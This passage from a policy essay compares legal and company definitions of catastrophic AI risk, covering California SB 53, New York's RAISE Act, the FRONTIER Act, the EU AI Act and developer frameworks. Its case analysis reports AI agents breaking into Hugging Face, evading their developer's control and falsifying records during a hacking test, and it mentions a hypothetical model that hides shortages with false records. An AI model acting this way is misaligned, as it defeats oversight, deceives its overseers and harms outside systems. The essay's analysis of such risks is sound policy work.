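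A simple model illustrates the disagreement. Suppose a society's capacity to cope with shocks can be at most 100. Each shock removes 10 points, and before the next one the society regains 12 per cent of whatever capacity it has left. The break-even starting point is about 93.3. A society that starts at 94 falls to 84, recovers to 94.08, and is back to full capacity after 21 shocks. One that starts at 93 falls to 83 and recovers only to 92.96. It declines slowly at first, then faster, and the fiftieth shock exhausts its capacity.

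The result depends heavily on the rate of recovery. At 15 per cent, the break-even point falls to about 77, so a society could lose more than a fifth of its capacity and still recover. At 10 per cent, even a society that starts at 100 declines. Jedlička in effect objects that people who see a danger will organise and raise the rate. Bales's argument implies that unrest, exhaustion and disinformation will lower it, though neither of them has measured it.

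### Could any harm count as existential?

If small harms can lead to an existential catastrophe, almost anything might qualify as an existential risk. Greaves discusses an extreme case in which someone helps a stranger across the road. This changes who is later born and leads, after a century, to a permanent totalitarian takeover. Under a definition based only on outcomes, helping the stranger was an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this arguably strange but not obviously a problem, because nobody could have foreseen the takeover and refusing to help might just as easily have led to the same result.

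As one solution, Kasirzadeh considers counting only causes whose effects are reasonably predictable, or would still occur if the starting conditions were slightly different. This would also limit the accumulative view. She accepts that not every social harm has existential implications, but offers no clear test for which ones do. A reasonable test is whether preventing the harm would noticeably reduce the chance of a permanent collapse. A biased hiring tool would be unjust but would probably not meet this test.

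### How to tell erosion from adjustment

In the simple model, the doomed society and the safe one start one point apart. After ten shocks they are at 92.3 and 95.4, and nobody could measure a real society that precisely. Kasirzadeh responds to worries about complexity by proposing that regulators monitor how AI harms build up in different sectors. But she leaves setting the thresholds and finding the warning signs to future research.

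Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, explain why gradual harm is hard to study even in individuals. If someone becomes more isolated while using a chatbot, the chatbot may be causing the isolation, the isolation may be leading them to use the chatbot, or both may be true. Change is not always harmful, since some studies have found that people feel less lonely after using an AI companion. Researchers therefore have to specify which outcome would be bad and what they are comparing it with. Harms that are hard to see may still be important, as Li and colleagues argue, but a lack of visible harm is not evidence that hidden harm exists.

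Large shocks are rare, so researchers would learn more from small ones, such as brief outages and emergency drills. Several measurements, repeated every year, could help to separate erosion from adjustment:

| Measurement | Sign of adjustment | Sign of erosion |
|---|---|---|
| Time to restore a service after outages of similar size | Stays the same or gets shorter | Gets longer |
| Share of normal work that staff can do without AI | Falls, but a tested backup fills the gap | Falls, and nothing replaces it |
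| Number of essential services that one failure stops | Stays the same or falls | Rises |
| Spare beds, staff and money between emergencies | Return to their earlier level | Recover less each time |
| Time from the first warning of an AI error to its correction | Gets shorter | Gets longer |

A worsening trend would not prove that AI was the cause, because budget cuts could have the same effect. Comparing hospitals that adopted AI early with similar ones that adopted it later would help separate AI's effect from other causes. Researchers would also need to look beyond national averages, which could hide recovery getting slower each year at rural hospitals if it was getting faster at city hospitals.

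These measurements could reveal a loss of resilience, but not whether it was permanent. Greaves notes that even if a dictatorship used AI to take over the world, people living shortly afterwards could not be certain that its rule would last. A government that saw its hospitals taking longer to recover from each outage would still have good reason to act.

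## How do laws and company frameworks define catastrophic AI risk?

The new American laws on catastrophic AI risk cover deaths, serious injuries and property damage from a single incident, and only when an AI model causes it in one of a few listed ways. Outages are not on the list, so the laws would give little help to a government whose hospitals were taking longer to recover from each AI outage. An older federal law defines catastrophe much more broadly but places no duties on AI companies. The EU's AI Act has a broad definition and places duties on companies, but it gives no figures for deaths or damage.

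### The federal definition of 2022

In December 2022 Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of a defence law. Its definitions now appear in the U.S. Code's *Domestic Security* title. The Act defines an existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". This is narrower than Bostrom's and Ord's definitions, which also cover a permanent worldwide dictatorship. Such a dictatorship would presumably fall under the Act's definition of global catastrophic risk, which is the risk of events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Neither of the Act's definitions sets a threshold in deaths or dollars.

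The Act also defines a smaller disaster, the "catastrophic incident", which causes extraordinary casualties, damage or disruption in an area and may rapidly exceed the resources of state and local governments. This is close to the OECD's test of whether a community can cope. "Global catastrophic and existential threats" include anything that could cause "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure", and the examples range from supervolcanoes to accidents with emerging technologies. The wording is loose enough that a threat to one country's power grid could count as global even if it harmed nobody abroad. It also covers infrastructure failure from any cause, so misalignment, a single point of failure and overreliance could all qualify.

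The Act only requires the government to study these risks. The Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency must coordinate an assessment, and Congress must receive a report every ten years. Pielke reports in *Global Existential Risks* that the Department of Homeland Security has published the first assessment. Ten years is a very long interval for AI, though it makes sense for supervolcanoes.

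### How three states arrived at the same figures

California's legislature tried to put figures on AI catastrophe in 2024, in a bill called SB 1047. An early version dealt with "hazardous capability", meaning that certain harms would be significantly harder to cause without the model. The California Senate Judiciary Committee listed these harms:

- a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties
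- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- at least $500 million of damage by a model that acts on its own in a way that would be criminal for a person

The version that passed applied to "critical harms", which the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech summarises as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It also covered other grave harms of comparable severity, but it did not specify how many casualties count as "mass casualties".

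SB 1047 would have barred developers from offering a model for commercial or public use if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or enable a critical harm, according to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. Mondaq, which republishes law firms' articles, adds that the bill would have required a "kill switch" in advanced models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 because he feared it would hold back innovation by the state's leading AI companies.

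A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has applied since 1 January 2026. The law replaced "mass casualties" with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, doubled the financial threshold to $1 billion and dropped the ban on risky releases. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the enacted text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), repealed the original article and adopted California's definition almost word for word. The original definition set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries.

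The Illinois General Assembly then passed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, according to the software distributor Carahsoft. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), an alert from another law firm, calls the act's definition "virtually identical" to California's and New York's. The Illinois and New York laws both take effect on 1 January 2027.

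A federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), uses the same two figures. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored it, and it went to committee on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that in mid-September the lead sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a November hearing and thought a full House vote was possible in December. The bill has no legal force unless it becomes law.

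The legislative findings that open the California and New York laws give no reason for choosing 50 people or $1 billion.

### SB 53 clause by clause

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk must be "foreseeable and material". The law defines neither word, but together they make likelihood part of a term that risk researchers often use for severity alone. This is practical because no company could write a safety plan for every conceivable disaster, but it also leaves room for dispute. For example, a developer might consider a one-in-10,000 chance of a biological attack immaterial. If the attack could kill a million people, the expected toll would be 100 deaths, twice the number in the law's threshold.

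The risk must arise from a frontier developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. A model can therefore pose a catastrophic risk before its release, for example if thieves could copy it from a server. The model only has to "materially contribute" to the harm, so the risk still counts if a terrorist would do most of the work. Training the model, including any later fine-tuning, must have taken more than 10^26 operations. A specialised model that read scans at every hospital in the country would fall outside the definition if its training took fewer operations.

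The harm must pass one of two thresholds. The first is the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. Deaths and serious injuries count equally, so an accident that seriously injured 51 people and killed nobody would meet this threshold.

The other threshold is more than $1 billion in "damage to, or loss of, property", whether tangible or intangible. Stolen money and destroyed databases would presumably count, but a fall in share prices would not. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists an exemption for lost equity value among the amendments to the bill, and the New York law and the FRONTIER Act have the same exclusion. Without this exclusion, a 1 per cent fall in the shares of a company worth $1 trillion would count as a $10 billion loss.

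The statutes do not settle whether business interruption counts, but lost sales probably do not. If a payments failure costs shops $3 billion in sales, the shops still have their goods and the customers still have their money, so on an ordinary reading nobody's property is damaged or lost. A lawyer could argue that the legislature would not have needed to exclude lost equity unless other financial losses counted. That argument is fairly weak because a share, unlike a sale that never happened, is property that someone already owns. Excluding lost sales would matter a great deal for AI outages, which may do most of their financial damage by stopping work.

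All the harm must arise from "a single incident", another term SB 53 leaves undefined. A computer virus that spread for a month might count as one incident, but a thousand unrelated deaths over a year would not. If a model gave the same dangerous medical advice to 60 people in different cities, a court would have to decide whether that was one incident or 60.

### The listed causes and exclusions

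Even an incident that kills thousands of people falls outside the definition unless the model does one of three things:

- gives "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

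The condition about human oversight may exclude a cyberattack that a criminal uses a model to plan, because a person is supervising the model if the criminal directs every step. The FRONTIER Act narrows this gap by adding cyber weapons to the first cause. It also replaces "expert-level assistance" with assistance that "is not publicly available", which could include help well below an expert's level.

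All four named crimes usually involve intent or something close to it, so the present laws fit a model whose behavior resembles deliberate crime much better than one whose behavior resembles incompetence. A hospital employee whose careless drug orders killed patients might be guilty of manslaughter, for example, but the laws do not list manslaughter. SB 1047 and New York's original RAISE Act had covered conduct that would be a crime of recklessness or gross negligence.

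"Evading control" is the cause closest to misalignment, but its limits are unclear. It plainly covers an agent that breaks out of its test environment. It might not cover a model that hides shortages by entering false stock records, because people could still switch that model off at any time. They leave it running only because they don't know there is a problem.

Three exclusions narrow the definition further. Information does not count if someone could get it in a "substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. This protects a developer whose model repeats a textbook, but it is harder to apply when a model combines facts from a hundred papers into one workable plan. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so a military use that killed 60 people by mistake might not qualify. Finally, harm that a model causes in combination with other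 software counts only if the model materially contributed to it.

California warns in its findings of catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions", but its definition of "catastrophic risk" includes malfunctions only when they resemble a crime or an escape. Other malfunctions may remain excluded, because the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer", but not "catastrophic risk".

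### What follows if a risk is catastrophic

SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a model and, normally every three months, send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from using models internally. The state can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. The law does not ban any models, so in practice its definition of catastrophic risk determines what companies have to write about. A developer could, without breaching the law, leave out the danger that half a country's hospitals depend on its model.

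New York allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. According to Carahsoft, Illinois has the same penalties. Illinois also requires yearly independent audits, starting in 2028.

All three laws require developers to report "critical safety incidents", some of which fall well below the threshold for catastrophe, such as a single death resulting from loss of control. Developers normally have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the limit is 24 hours in all three states.

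The FRONTIER Act would attach much stronger powers to the definition. If a model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending one, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its development, release or internal use. A provisional order could last 45 days and a final order 90 days. The Secretary could renew a final order after making new findings. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors, gives the maximum penalty for violating an order as $10 million a day. The summary also describes the threshold as 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, but the bill requires more than 50.

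The Secretary could not use this power against a model merely because too many hospitals depended on it. This limit may be sensible, since suspending the model would cause the outage that people feared. But the bill would also stop states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on AI developers for catastrophic risk, and its sponsors aim this clause at the California, New York and Illinois laws. If the bill passed, states might no longer be able to require developers to report on single points of failure.

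### Systemic risk in the EU

The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through products and services built on the models. The Act presumes a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure.

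The definition does not require a single incident, a minimum number of deaths or a particular cause. It mentions reach, which fits a model that thousands of organisations share, and the Act's preamble mentions major accidents and disruptions of critical sectors. A developer could still argue that an ordinary software fault is not "specific to" high-impact capabilities, because simple programs can crash too.

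A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply. It lists four systemic risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The first three closely match the causes in the American laws, which have no equivalent of the fourth. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. The list doesn't include single points of failure or overreliance, so a company that did little beyond assessing the four listed risks would probably give both less attention.

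| Text | Severity | Permitted causes | Exclusions | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 Act, in force | Extinction, or major harm to civilisation at the global scale | Any | None listed | A government assessment and reports every ten years |
| SB 1047, vetoed | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage | Weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, crimes with limited human oversight, comparable grave harms | Public information; no material contribution by the model | Ban on releases that pose an unreasonable risk |
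| SB 53, in force | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in one incident | Help with weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks or serious crimes, evading control | Public information; lawful federal activity; no material contribution; lost equity value | Published framework and reports |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As SB 53 | As SB 53 | As SB 53 | As SB 53, with faster reports and higher penalties |
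| SB 315, from January 2027 | As SB 53 | As SB 53 | Public information; lawful federal activity; no material contribution | As the RAISE Act, with outside audits from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act, in committee in September 2026 | As SB 53 | As SB 53, plus help with cyber weapons | As SB 53 | Reports, audits and emergency suspension of models |
| EU AI Act, in force | Significant impact on the EU market, with no figures | Any specific to high-impact capabilities | None listed | Duty to assess and reduce the risk; fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher |

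### What the companies use

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework focuses on "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. Economic damage is broader than property damage and would include lost sales. But OpenAI closely tracks a danger only if it meets further conditions, including that the harm would be instantaneous or irremediable. Slow harm from overreliance would fit that condition poorly, at least until it became irreversible. OpenAI tracked biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities most closely.

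Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophe. The policy covered devastation that a model directly caused and that would not have happened without the model, a stricter test than SB 53's "materially contribute". The 2024 and 2025 versions relied mainly on what a model could do, such as significantly helping people with basic technical training to make a biological weapon.

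Google DeepMind sets no numerical threshold for severe harm. In the company's plan for AGI safety, Shah and colleagues address harms large enough to "significantly harm humanity" and leave society to decide whether a given harm is severe. It is reasonable for a company not to decide alone how many deaths the public should tolerate, but until society decides, the company's engineers still have to choose when to stop a release.

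The companies mostly judge severity by testing a model's capabilities, because a developer can measure what a model knows about viruses but not how many people a future attack would kill. This reasoning is incomplete unless the company explains why a certain test score corresponds to thousands of deaths rather than 20.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. The companies generally did not state in numbers how much risk they would accept, or specify which capabilities would make them pause development.

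Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) concluded in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* that OpenAI's policy calls for evaluation of only a small minority of AI risks and allows the company's chief executive to release systems with more dangerous capabilities than the framework normally permits. Both reviews cover written policies, so a company could be more or less careful in practice than its score suggests.

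SB 53 limits how far companies in California can rely on their own thresholds. The state counts an attack that kills 60 people as catastrophic, so large developers' frameworks have to cover harm on that scale as well as events that kill thousands.

### Do the deaths and dollars match?

Most of these definitions pair a number of people with a sum of money. One way to compare the two is the value of a statistical life, which US agencies use to decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's official value of a statistical life for 2024 is $13.7 million.

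The last two columns below are calculated from that value and are not part of any definition. OpenAI gives its figures as plurals, such as "thousands", rather than exact numbers, so the table uses low readings of 2,000 deaths and $200 billion.

| Definition | People | Money | Dollars per person | Deaths equal in value to the financial threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | "Mass casualties" | $500 million | Cannot be calculated | About 36 |
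| SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315, FRONTIER Act | 50 | $1 billion | $20 million | 73 |
| OpenAI | 2,000 | $200 billion | $100 million | 14,600 |
| Saeri and colleagues | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 | 7,300 |
| Bostrom and Cirkovic | 10 million | $10 trillion | $1 million | 730,000 |

The two thresholds in the American laws come closest to matching at the official value of a life. Their financial threshold is equivalent to 73 deaths, about one and a half times their threshold of 50 deaths. OpenAI's financial threshold is equivalent to about seven times its threshold for deaths. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, the financial threshold is the lower of the two, because $100 billion is equivalent to 7,300 deaths and the threshold for deaths is a million.

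In the American laws, the financial threshold matches the threshold for harm to people less closely for serious injuries than for deaths. The Department of Transportation values an injury it classes as serious at 10.5 per cent of a death, so 51 such injuries, the lowest threshold for harm to people, come to about $73 million. The financial threshold is nearly 14 times that amount.

The comparison is only a rough check, because people's willingness to pay for small reductions in risk may be a poor guide to the value of preventing a disaster that kills thousands at once. The result also depends on the country. Britain officially values preventing a death at around £2 million, which would make $1 billion equal to several hundred deaths. Neither figure shows where the threshold should be, but a definition whose two halves differ by a factor of 100 needs some explanation.

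### Four cases

The definitions differ most clearly when applied to particular events, such as the four cases below. The first happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The other three are hypothetical. In the second, a faulty update stops a frontier model that hospitals and banks both use, 60 patients die, and businesses lose $3 billion in sales. The third repeats the Horizon scandal with a frontier model in place of the accounting software. In the fourth, a terrorist kills 60 people with a biological weapon after getting expert-level help from a model.

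The first three cases each mainly test one driver, and the fourth tests deliberate misuse. The laws concern risks rather than past events, so the table shows whether each text would cover the risk of such an event.

| Text | Hugging Face (misalignment) | Faulty update (single point of failure) | Horizon pattern (overreliance) | Biological attack (misuse) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 Act | No | Possibly, as a failure of critical infrastructure | No | No, unless it threatened to spread much further |
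| SB 1047 | No, too little damage | Possibly, under the catch-all | Unlikely | Probably, if 60 deaths are "mass casualties" |
| SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | Listed causes, but too little damage | No listed cause | No | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act | Listed causes, but too little damage | No listed cause | No | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Probably | Arguable | Arguable | Yes |
| OpenAI's framework | Tracked capability, but too little damage | No | No | Tracked capability, but too few deaths |

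The Hugging Face intrusion meets the American laws' test of cause in two ways, because the agents evaded OpenAI's control and carried out a cyberattack without meaningful supervision. *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026), a Los Angeles Times commentary, compares their actions to a string of white-collar felonies. But nobody died, and there is no sign of damage near $1 billion. A similar intrusion into a bank could count as a catastrophic risk if it might foreseeably destroy or steal that much.

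It is less clear whether OpenAI had to report the intrusion under SB 53, the only one of the three state laws then in force. Under SB 53, loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, lawmakers had narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause harm. A model's use of deception to defeat its developer's controls also counts, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Some of the agents falsified their records during a test of hacking, so this provision arguably applied. Under the FRONTIER Act, loss of control would be reportable even if it harmed nobody.

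The 60 deaths from the faulty update exceed the American threshold, whether or not the $3 billion in lost sales counts as property damage. But the risk falls outside all three state laws and the FRONTIER Act, because a model that merely stops working has not helped to make a weapon, committed a listed crime or evaded control. The laws would cover the risk if the model had killed the same patients by attacking the hospitals' computers on its own. The model's reach and the effect on public health both support including the risk under the EU's definition, but a developer could argue that the update was an ordinary fault.

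The Horizon pattern meets almost none of the American criteria. The wrongs happen one at a time over many years, so there is no single incident. People make the accusations and bring the prosecutions, so the model does not act without human oversight. A wrongful conviction is neither an injury nor property damage, although the money victims hand over would count as lost property. Compensation in Britain passed £1 billion, which is above the $1 billion threshold, but that total covers thousands of separate claims. The EU's definition includes harm to fundamental rights, but this kind of harm fits more naturally under the AI Act's separate category of "high-risk" systems, which covers uses such as deciding claims for public benefits.

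Only the biological attack fits the American definitions easily. Its 60 deaths would count as moderate on the UK Government's scale, if officials considered deaths alone, and as "substantial" in the survey by Saeri and colleagues. Both ratings are two levels below catastrophic. Sixty deaths is also far fewer than the thousands in OpenAI's definition. If the terrorist had seriously harmed 50 people instead of 60, the attack would not have passed the American threshold, but a developer might still have had to plan for such an attack because the next one could kill more.

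## Which definition should policy use?

California originally used its thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, to decide what large AI developers must plan for. In 2026 members of Congress, and then Anthropic, proposed using the same thresholds to decide when the government may stop a model altogether. A threshold can be reasonable for one of these purposes but not the other.

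### How high should the bar be?

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been sharing privately with members of Congress. According to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of harm above California's figures. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Only the Department of Commerce could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model.

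According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Commerce would have to make its own detailed case in court, separate from any independent evaluator's findings. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a halt would harm the developer, its users and the public. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model by issuing an order.

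Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft in a statement that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced and answered point by point. Cimino said the figures came directly from California law and limited only the power to halt a model. Companies would still be liable for smaller harms, he said, and the government would keep its export controls and other national security powers. He wanted courts to be able to act quickly in an emergency, as they can over dangerous workplaces, but thought the power to halt a model was substantial enough to need protection against abuse. He conceded that the bar must not be so high that nobody uses the power, and that it was probably time to revisit the thresholds.

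The fear of abuse has some basis. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, quoted by Mowshowitz in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, called the draft "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. But he noted that emergency powers would be among the easiest for a president to misuse against a disliked AI company. In June, an export-control order had already forced Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide. Mowshowitz, however, sees that order as a reason to create a formal power. Because the government can already stop a model first and argue later, he would prefer a power that companies could quickly challenge in court to an improvised one.

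Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, argued that the draft would leave people less protected against catastrophe than existing law does. He read it as stopping state courts and legislatures from suspending a model to prevent imminent catastrophic harm. He also thought the remaining federal power would be very hard to use, because Commerce would have to show that no alternative would prevent the catastrophe. Finally, he objected that the draft would require the judge to weigh the harm of halting a model but not the harm of leaving it running. This objection may be overstated, because a judge would presumably have to find an imminent risk of catastrophe before ordering a halt.

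His complaint about the states is harder to answer, and Anthropic partly accepted it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the company told lawmakers it would rewrite the bill's wording on state law. Cimino said the new version would make clearer that states keep an important role in regulating a company's ability to shut down a model.

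Mowshowitz criticised the figures themselves. The Hugging Face breach would not have met them, yet he thought any reasonable person would agree that OpenAI should have had to report it. His example is a better argument about reporting than about blocking. According to Cimino, the draft has a separate duty to report when a model breaks containment and gets into outside systems, which would seem to cover the breach. Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the blocking power would not cover fraud committed with AI, however much money was lost. That is true, but prosecutors could still charge the people who committed the fraud.

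How soon a harm must be expected may matter more in this dispute than how large it must be. Suppose a model can give expert-level help in making a pandemic virus. The virus might kill a million people, so lowering the threshold from 50 deaths to five would change nothing. But if officials know of no one planning an attack, a judge might well decide that the risk is not imminent. By the time officials learn of someone, the attacker may already have the instructions.

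Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent checks on AI companies, raised this problem when it welcomed the FRONTIER Act. It asked Congress to let the government push companies to close gaps in their safeguards early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". An early order to fix a safeguard costs a company far less than a shutdown, but officials would have to decide that the safeguard was inadequate before anything had gone wrong, and they might be mistaken. A power to order repairs therefore needs a published standard for what counts as adequate, though such a standard is less necessary for stopping an obvious emergency.

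### The bills in December 2026

None of these proposals had become law by the start of December. Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November, and the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

Representative Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's lead Democratic sponsor, published an outline of a revised version on 19 November. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), the revision would let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, which is close to what Fathom wanted. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) adds that the revision would leave more protective state laws in force, and that its full text had not been published by 29 November. *November 2026 US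 Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan might go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

A rival House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a reported incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it was still in committee on 26 November, though Lieu hoped to pass it before the old Congress ended. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* mentions a draft on catastrophic AI risk by Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz, but does not say how the draft defines that risk. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the new majorities to press for rules on frontier models, but warns in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation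 In The New Congress* (2026) that divided government makes their scope and timing uncertain.

### One incident or a lasting condition?

California's definition requires the harm to come from a single incident. The best argument for this rule is that people can tell whether somebody has broken it. A prosecutor can establish when an attack happened, who died and what the model contributed. A developer can plan for an event it can picture, and a judge deciding whether to shut down a business worth billions needs a clear test. A vague duty to avoid harming "society" would give officials wide discretion, and a company could not know in advance how to satisfy them.

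However, the rule leaves room for dispute about what counts as one event. Insurers have argued over this for decades because many policies pay up to a limit for each occurrence. The World Trade Center's insurance covered about $3.5 billion per occurrence. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, one jury found that most of the insurers before it owed money for a single occurrence. Another jury, considering differently worded policies, found that there had been two. Lawyers could dispute at least as easily whether a model's bad advice to 60 patients was one event.

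A definition based on lasting conditions would cover what the single-incident rule misses. A country whose hospitals all depend on one model is in danger even on days when nothing fails. Such a definition also covers slow harm, because a regulator can add up deaths over a year without having to show that they happened on the same day. Drug regulators similarly collect scattered reports of side effects and may withdraw a medicine when the pattern becomes clear, even though no single death would have justified it.

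Banking offers a precedent for enforcing a rule about conditions. Since 2011 the Financial Stability Board has published a yearly list of the banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide. Supervisors score large banks on size, connections to other institutions, how easily others could take over their services, complexity and cross-border business. Banks on the list must hold extra capital, and supervisors can require this without proving that a bank has done anything wrong or waiting for it to fail.

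Regulators could score AI models in a similar way, but the score would be harder to enforce. A bank's supervisors can read its accounts, while a model developer may not know which hospitals use its model through other companies' software. Any cut-off would also produce odd results. If the rule applied to models used by more than a quarter of hospitals, it would exempt a supplier with 24 per cent. It would also miss two software companies with 20 per cent each that had built their products on the same model, unless somebody traced both products back to that model.

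The hospitals chose the supplier, and each may have chosen well, so fining the supplier for being popular would be unfair and might push hospitals towards a worse product. A definition based on conditions is therefore better for imposing duties, such as keeping a tested backup, than for punishment. The single-incident rule is better for penalising someone or stopping them from doing business, because both require a clear account of what they did or are about to do.

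### Should existential risk come first?

Bostrom and Ord would draw the most important line between catastrophes that are permanent and those that are not. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom recommends a rule of thumb he calls "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. His reasons include the number of future lives at stake and the fact that humanity could not learn from such a catastrophe afterwards.

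Ord adds in *The Precipice* that governments neglect such risks because most of the benefit of preventing them goes to people in other countries and future generations, who have no vote. He notes that the body overseeing the worldwide ban on biological weapons had a smaller yearly budget than an average McDonald's restaurant. He also gives reasons to prioritize these risks that don't depend on counting future lives, such as the interests of people alive now and what humanity owes to past generations for what they built. These reasons may still persuade a reader who rejects Bostrom's arithmetic.

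In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp accept that studying global catastrophe is vital but object to how this tradition does it. They argue that the dominant framework, which they call the "techno-utopian approach", mixes the question of what might kill people or destroy societies, which evidence can help to answer, with the question of what sort of future humanity ought to want, on which people disagree deeply. If "existential risk" means losing humanity's potential, whoever defines that potential has settled the second question for everyone else. Cremer and Kemp also fear that the promise of preventing the worst possible outcome could justify dangerous measures. Bostrom had suggested in 2019 that preventing disaster might require extremely intensive surveillance in a world where small groups could easily build devastating weapons.

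Their objection is strong against a legal definition based on "potential" or "technological maturity", but much weaker against one based on extinction or a million deaths, because almost everyone agrees that these are bad. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to keep studying extinction and global catastrophe, but separately from the ethics of ideal futures. The federal Act of 2022 already does something similar by defining existential risk as human extinction alone.

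Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), two computer scientists at Princeton, question the priority for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology* they argue that AI will spread through society over decades, as electricity did, and that people will keep control of it by familiar means. They recommend building resilience, a society's ability to cope with harm whose form it cannot predict, through measures such as protecting whistleblowers, reporting incidents, and strengthening defences that work whichever AI an attacker uses. They think restricting powerful AI to a few trusted companies would make matters worse, because it would reduce competition and create single points of failure.

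This is the best reason for caution about a definition aimed only at existential risk. If the definition leads to a licensing system under which two companies supply every hospital and bank, a measure against one driver of risk will have made another worse. Resilience is also useful if the pessimists are wrong, since a hospital that can work without AI is better off in a flood or a strike. It is weakest against sudden harm. A society can adapt to harms that arrive one after another, but preparations that limit a week-long outage would not help much against a system that had already taken control of the means of recovery. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that scenario speculative, and their advice depends heavily on that judgment being right.

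An existential threshold would be useless as a legal trigger for action, however important the risk, because no court could establish that a collapse would be permanent and no regulator could penalise a company after extinction. Laws meant to prevent existential catastrophe must be triggered by smaller, earlier harms and warning signs.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

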